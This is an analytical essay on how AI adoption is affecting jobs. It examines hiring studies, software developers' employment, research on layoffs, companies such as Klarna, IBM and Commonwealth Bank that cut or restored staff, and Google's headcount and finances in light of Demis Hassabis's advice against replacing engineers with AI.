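It is hard to work out from studies of AI adopters how many jobs have disappeared overall. Two insurers might each hire ten graduates a year until one adopts AI and hires only six. If the other still hires ten, four jobs have gone. If it hires 14 by taking on the four its rival turned away, no jobs have gone, but the difference between the companies has doubled from four to eight. The comparison can also understate job losses. In Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's data, a company that gives every employee an AI subscription without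 recruiting a specialist would count as a non-adopter. If it also hires fewer juniors, the difference shrinks.

Companies that adopted AI may also have differed from the others to begin with. A company that advertises for AI specialists is probably large and technically ambitious, and many such companies hired heavily in 2021. Comparing each company with its own past controls for permanent differences between companies, but not for a hiring boom that was about to end anyway.

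The payroll study avoids some of these problems, because an unfilled job is missing from the payroll whether or not the company has announced anything or officially adopted AI. But SIEPR notes that the study's employment trends come from a fixed set of firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so they leave out new companies and, for example, a 23-year-old programmer who joins a start-up founded in 2024. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that young people who were good with AI might end up working in small ventures. If he is right, the payroll data will make their prospects look worse than they are. The household survey does include people at new companies, which may be one reason its gap is smaller.

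### The job market for software developers

Overall employment of software developers has grown by about a fifth since ChatGPT came out, reaching 2.5 million in February 2026, according to Bessen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already replaced programmers on a large scale, especially since technology companies announced many layoffs over the same period. Many of the people they laid off must have found similar work elsewhere, often outside the technology industry.

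Young developers have fared much worse. In the first version of the Canaries study, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. They are too small a group to pull down the total. If 10 of every 100 developers were in that age group in 2022 and their number fell to eight, adding 21 older developers would still bring the total to 119.

Job postings look worse than total employment, though most of the decline is not recent. The job site Indeed's index of US software developer postings, set to 100 in early 2020, rose above 200 in early 2022, fell most steeply between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and was around 65 by mid-2025. AI coding agents hardly existed during the steepest part of the fall, so the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates are better explanations for it than AI.

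Postings then began to recover. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that Indeed postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and in May Manyika said that demand for developers was "actually going up". The recovery started from a low level, since an 11% rise from 65 brings the index only to about 72. The rise still shows that demand was increasing while coding agents were improving fastest, as Hassabis and Manyika would expect. But some of the new demand comes from companies spending heavily to build AI products, and it may not last if that spending falls.

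Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. A company can fill ten jobs from one posting, or leave a posting up for months without hiring anyone. A rise in postings is also little help to beginners if most of the jobs require five years' experience.

The employment figures are fairly reassuring for engineers who already have jobs. They are less reassuring for people trying to enter the profession, as Hassabis predicted in January. A company that keeps all its engineers but stops recruiting graduates adds nothing to Challenger's count. It will have fewer experienced engineers in ten years unless it can hire them from companies that kept training beginners.

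## How companies that cut staff and companies that kept them have fared

If Hassabis is right that replacing engineers with AI is a mistake, companies that do it should do worse than if they had kept them. Most layoffs attributed to AI are too recent to test this, but researchers have studied ordinary layoffs for decades.

### What happens after ordinary layoffs

*Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) examined 537 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Those that cut more than 5% of their staff while keeping nearly all their plants and equipment did not earn significantly higher returns afterwards than other companies in their industries. Companies that disposed of plants and equipment along with the jobs did better than their industries. Cutting staff alone was apparently not enough to make a company more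 profitable, though it didn't usually ruin the company either.

Layoffs may save less than expected partly because other employees then resign. Trevor and Nyberg (2008) estimated in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* that laying off 1% of staff raises voluntary departures by 31%. At a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of whom resign in an ordinary year, laying off ten people would lead to another 31 resignations, or 41 extra departures in total. The company doesn't choose who resigns, and the additional people who do can probably find work elsewhere easily.

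Layoffs may also lead to fewer new ideas, which matters a good deal for Hassabis's argument. For *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, Amabile and Conti (1999) surveyed staff at a large high-technology company before, during and after a major round of layoffs. Creativity fell during the layoffs and recovered only modestly later. The study covered a single company, but it was the kind Hassabis has in mind.

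None of these studies could assign layoffs at random, and companies that cut staff often differ beforehand from those that don't. If a furniture chain lost a fifth of its sales, dismissed a tenth of its staff and then earned less than its rivals, a simple comparison would make the layoffs look harmful, even if they had saved it from bankruptcy. Employees also tend to leave companies they expect to fail, whether or not there are layoffs. The companies of the 1980s couldn't give the departed employees' work to AI, so their experience is only a rough guide to what happens when a company can.

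### Regret and rehiring after AI layoffs

The most quoted evidence of regret comes from an early 2025 survey of over 1,000 senior managers by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In the survey, 39% said their organisations had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21% of everyone surveyed, far fewer than headlines about most employers regretting AI layoffs suggest.

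A manager might also call the decision wrong because they dismissed the wrong ten people, while still thinking ten was the right number. The 55% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many managers regret ordinary layoffs or keeping staff they turned out not to need. Orgvue also benefits if employers conclude that they plan their workforces badly.

Rehiring is firmer evidence than regret because it costs the company money. Visier, a workforce-data company, analyzed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer, Axios reported in November 2025. The figure covers layoffs of every kind, so it can't be used to tell whether AI layoffs go wrong more often. It also leaves out jobs that went to new people, perhaps at lower pay or in another country.

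In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. It had evidently misjudged how much work the bot would take over, but it could correct the mistake quickly because only 45 jobs were involved and a union was watching closely.

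The Swedish payments company Klarna made a more famous but much less complete reversal. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality". The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

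Klarna kept shrinking after Siemiatkowski admitted to a problem with the quality of one service, though many reports treated his admission as proof that replacing staff had failed. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and the company's revenue had more than doubled since 2022.

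Klarna's experience fits poorly with a simple version of Hassabis's argument, though it concerns customer support more than engineering. It also suggests that how a company shrinks matters, because waiting for people to leave gives it time to notice unhappy customers before it loses too many experienced staff.

### IBM's junior staff

IBM has tried both approaches. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years, and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for those jobs. Two years later he told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. IBM's total employment had still risen, because it had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople.

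In February 2026 IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expected AI to do. According to IBTimes UK, IBM's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, later said that junior employees in her department who used to answer staff enquiries in call centres now work alongside a chatbot and help to train it. She urged other companies to ask what growth AI can drive.

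This is close to what Hassabis recommends, and it goes further by including beginners. But LaMoreaux gave no figures for the new arrangement's results, and tripling a small intake may still leave it small. IBM also announced in November 2025 that it would lay off a low single-digit percentage of its staff. Even with better figures, it would be too early to judge the policy, because the benefit of training beginners should come mostly in later years, once they are experienced.

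### Google's own record

Google is the obvious test of Hassabis's advice, since he said Google itself would like to do more work. The table uses the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and year-end headcounts collected by the data site TickerLeague.

| Year | Employees at year end | Revenue | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 190,234 | $283 billion | $31 billion |
| 2023 | 182,502 | $307 billion | $32 billion |
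| 2024 | 183,323 | $350 billion | $53 billion |
| 2025 | 190,820 | $403 billion | $91 billion |
| 2026 | 198,933 (end of June) | $357 billion (nine months) | $132 billion (nine months) |

Alphabet ended 2025 with only 586 more employees than three years earlier but 42% more revenue, which looks like doing more with the same staff. Its staffing policy wasn't steady over that period, though. Google announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, and Alphabet's headcount fell to 179,582 by June 2024. That autumn its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, was still promising investors further savings and spoke of "optimizing our head count growth" (FXStreet, 2024).

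Alphabet's workforce then grew in every quarter up to June 2026, when the company reported 198,933 employees (Alphabet, 2026). dev.ua's *The AI boom did not prevent Google from increasing its staff*, citing Business Insider, put the increase over the previous year at 11,830 employees, including more than 4,000 in the second quarter. So Google was growing fastest in the months when Meta made its layoffs and Hassabis gave his interview.

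Alphabet's revenue grew by 24% over the year to June, while its workforce grew by 6%. Between 2016 and 2022, its workforce grew by about 18% a year and its revenue by 21%. The company now hires far fewer people for each extra dollar it earns. AI may be part of the reason, but Google also hired heavily during the pandemic. Revenue can also rise without engineers working any faster, if advertisers pay more or customers rent more computing power.

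It is harder to tell whether Google employs more engineers, because it did not say which jobs had grown. Pay in research and development rose by $2.9 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That suggests hiring, but the company-wide cost of paying staff in shares rose by $2 billion over the same period, so Google may just be paying its existing engineers more. Alphabet also spent more on acquisitions in the first half of 2026, and its headcount includes employees of the companies it buys, whom Google did not recruit.

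Google's statements about engineers are consistent with Hassabis's. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2025, Sundar Pichai said he expected to employ more engineers into 2026 "because it allows us to do more". That same week he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had increased the company's engineering speed by about 10%. A company whose revenue grows by 24% can easily use 10% more engineering, so a gain of that size hardly forces it to choose between expansion and layoffs. Google has not yet shown that it would keep everyone if engineers became three or four times as productive.

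Google also kept cutting jobs in some areas while adding them in others. SQ Magazine reports that the company laid off about 200 people in sales and partnerships in May 2025, and that it offered voluntary buyouts that year in several divisions, including search, advertising and engineering. Paying engineers to leave is hard to reconcile with having a million ideas and too few people to work on them. Google may have wanted engineers with different skills, but any company could say the same about its layoffs. More than 200 contractors who reviewed AI-generated content also lost their work in late 2025. Alphabet's headcount does not include contractors.

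Google employees also worried about layoffs, even in a quarter when Alphabet was announcing its fastest hiring in years. In July 2026 they held rallies across the United States to demand better protection against layoffs, and about 4,500 of them signed a petition to Pichai and three other executives, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The signatories made up over 2% of Alphabet's staff.

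### What Google gains from the advice

Google sells coding tools, and an employer that keeps 100 engineers will generally buy more of them than one that keeps 60. But some customers will pay for the tools only if they can save on salaries, so staff cuts can also help Google's sales. Google gains more reliably when customers use AI to take on extra work, because much of that work runs on computers they rent from Google. Its cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

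Google also competes for staff. In June 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% in a day after two leading researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left. Hassabis told Semafor that the job market was the most "ferociously competitive" the technology industry had ever seen. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced in August that he was leaving too, to found a company with three other prominent Google engineers and researchers. Google therefore has good reason to want to be known for valuing its engineers.

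However, Google can also gain when rivals dismiss engineers or drive them away, because it can hire them. If Meta had followed Hassabis's advice, Google would have had fewer unhappy Meta engineers to recruit, so in that respect he was arguing slightly against his employer's interest. Competition for a few famous researchers also shows little about whether companies need thousands of ordinary programmers.

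A bigger difficulty for other employers is that Google can afford to expand. Its hiring has accompanied extraordinary demand for its products, and it seems to have expanded most where customers were already waiting. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, pay in the cloud division rose by 26% and revenue by 82%. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the revenue growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services. In the division that includes search and YouTube, pay rose by 9% and revenue by 15%.

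Alphabet can also afford to wait for new projects to pay off, because it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. A hypothetical hotel-software company with $2 million in the bank that loses $500,000 a month would run out of money in four months. If its engineers had an excellent idea that would earn $10 million but take a year to build, the company might still have to lay people off, even though it doesn't lack imagination.

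Hassabis's advice therefore applies best to companies with both promising projects and the money to pay for them. This limits the advice but doesn't refute it, because a manager can check both conditions without trusting Google. The conditions also do little to excuse Amazon and Meta, which were both large, growing and highly profitable when they cut jobs.

### The same spending without the layoffs

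Alphabet was under similar financial pressure to Meta, whose best defence for its layoffs is that it needed the money for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure, 21% more than the cash its operations brought in, Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

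In June 2026 alone, Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by issuing common and preferred shares. If it dismissed a tenth of its staff, as Meta did, and each job cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year, it would save $6 billion to $10 billion annually and need five to eight years to save as much as it raised that month. A rich company can therefore pay for data centres without cutting staff, at least while investors are willing to fund it.

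Borrowing has raised Alphabet's interest expense from $261 million in the second quarter of 2025 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, and its new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Alphabet can also earn back its spending by renting its data centres to cloud customers, while Meta depends mainly on advertising, so investors might reasonably have been less patient with Meta.

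Alphabet's results also don't prove that keeping staff was the better strategy. Its revenue grew by 25% in the third quarter, but Block, which had cut two in five of its employees, increased its gross profit by 22%. Rapid growth gave Alphabet a reason to hire, so its growth can't be simply the result of hiring.

Meta could make a fairer comparison than outsiders can. Some of its engineering teams presumably shrank much more than others, but all of them worked for the same company with much the same AI tools. If the teams that shrank most later released fewer useful features or had more failures than similar teams, that would be fairly good evidence for Hassabis's view. Meta would have to account for how it chose the teams, since executives may have removed people from products they already considered unimportant.
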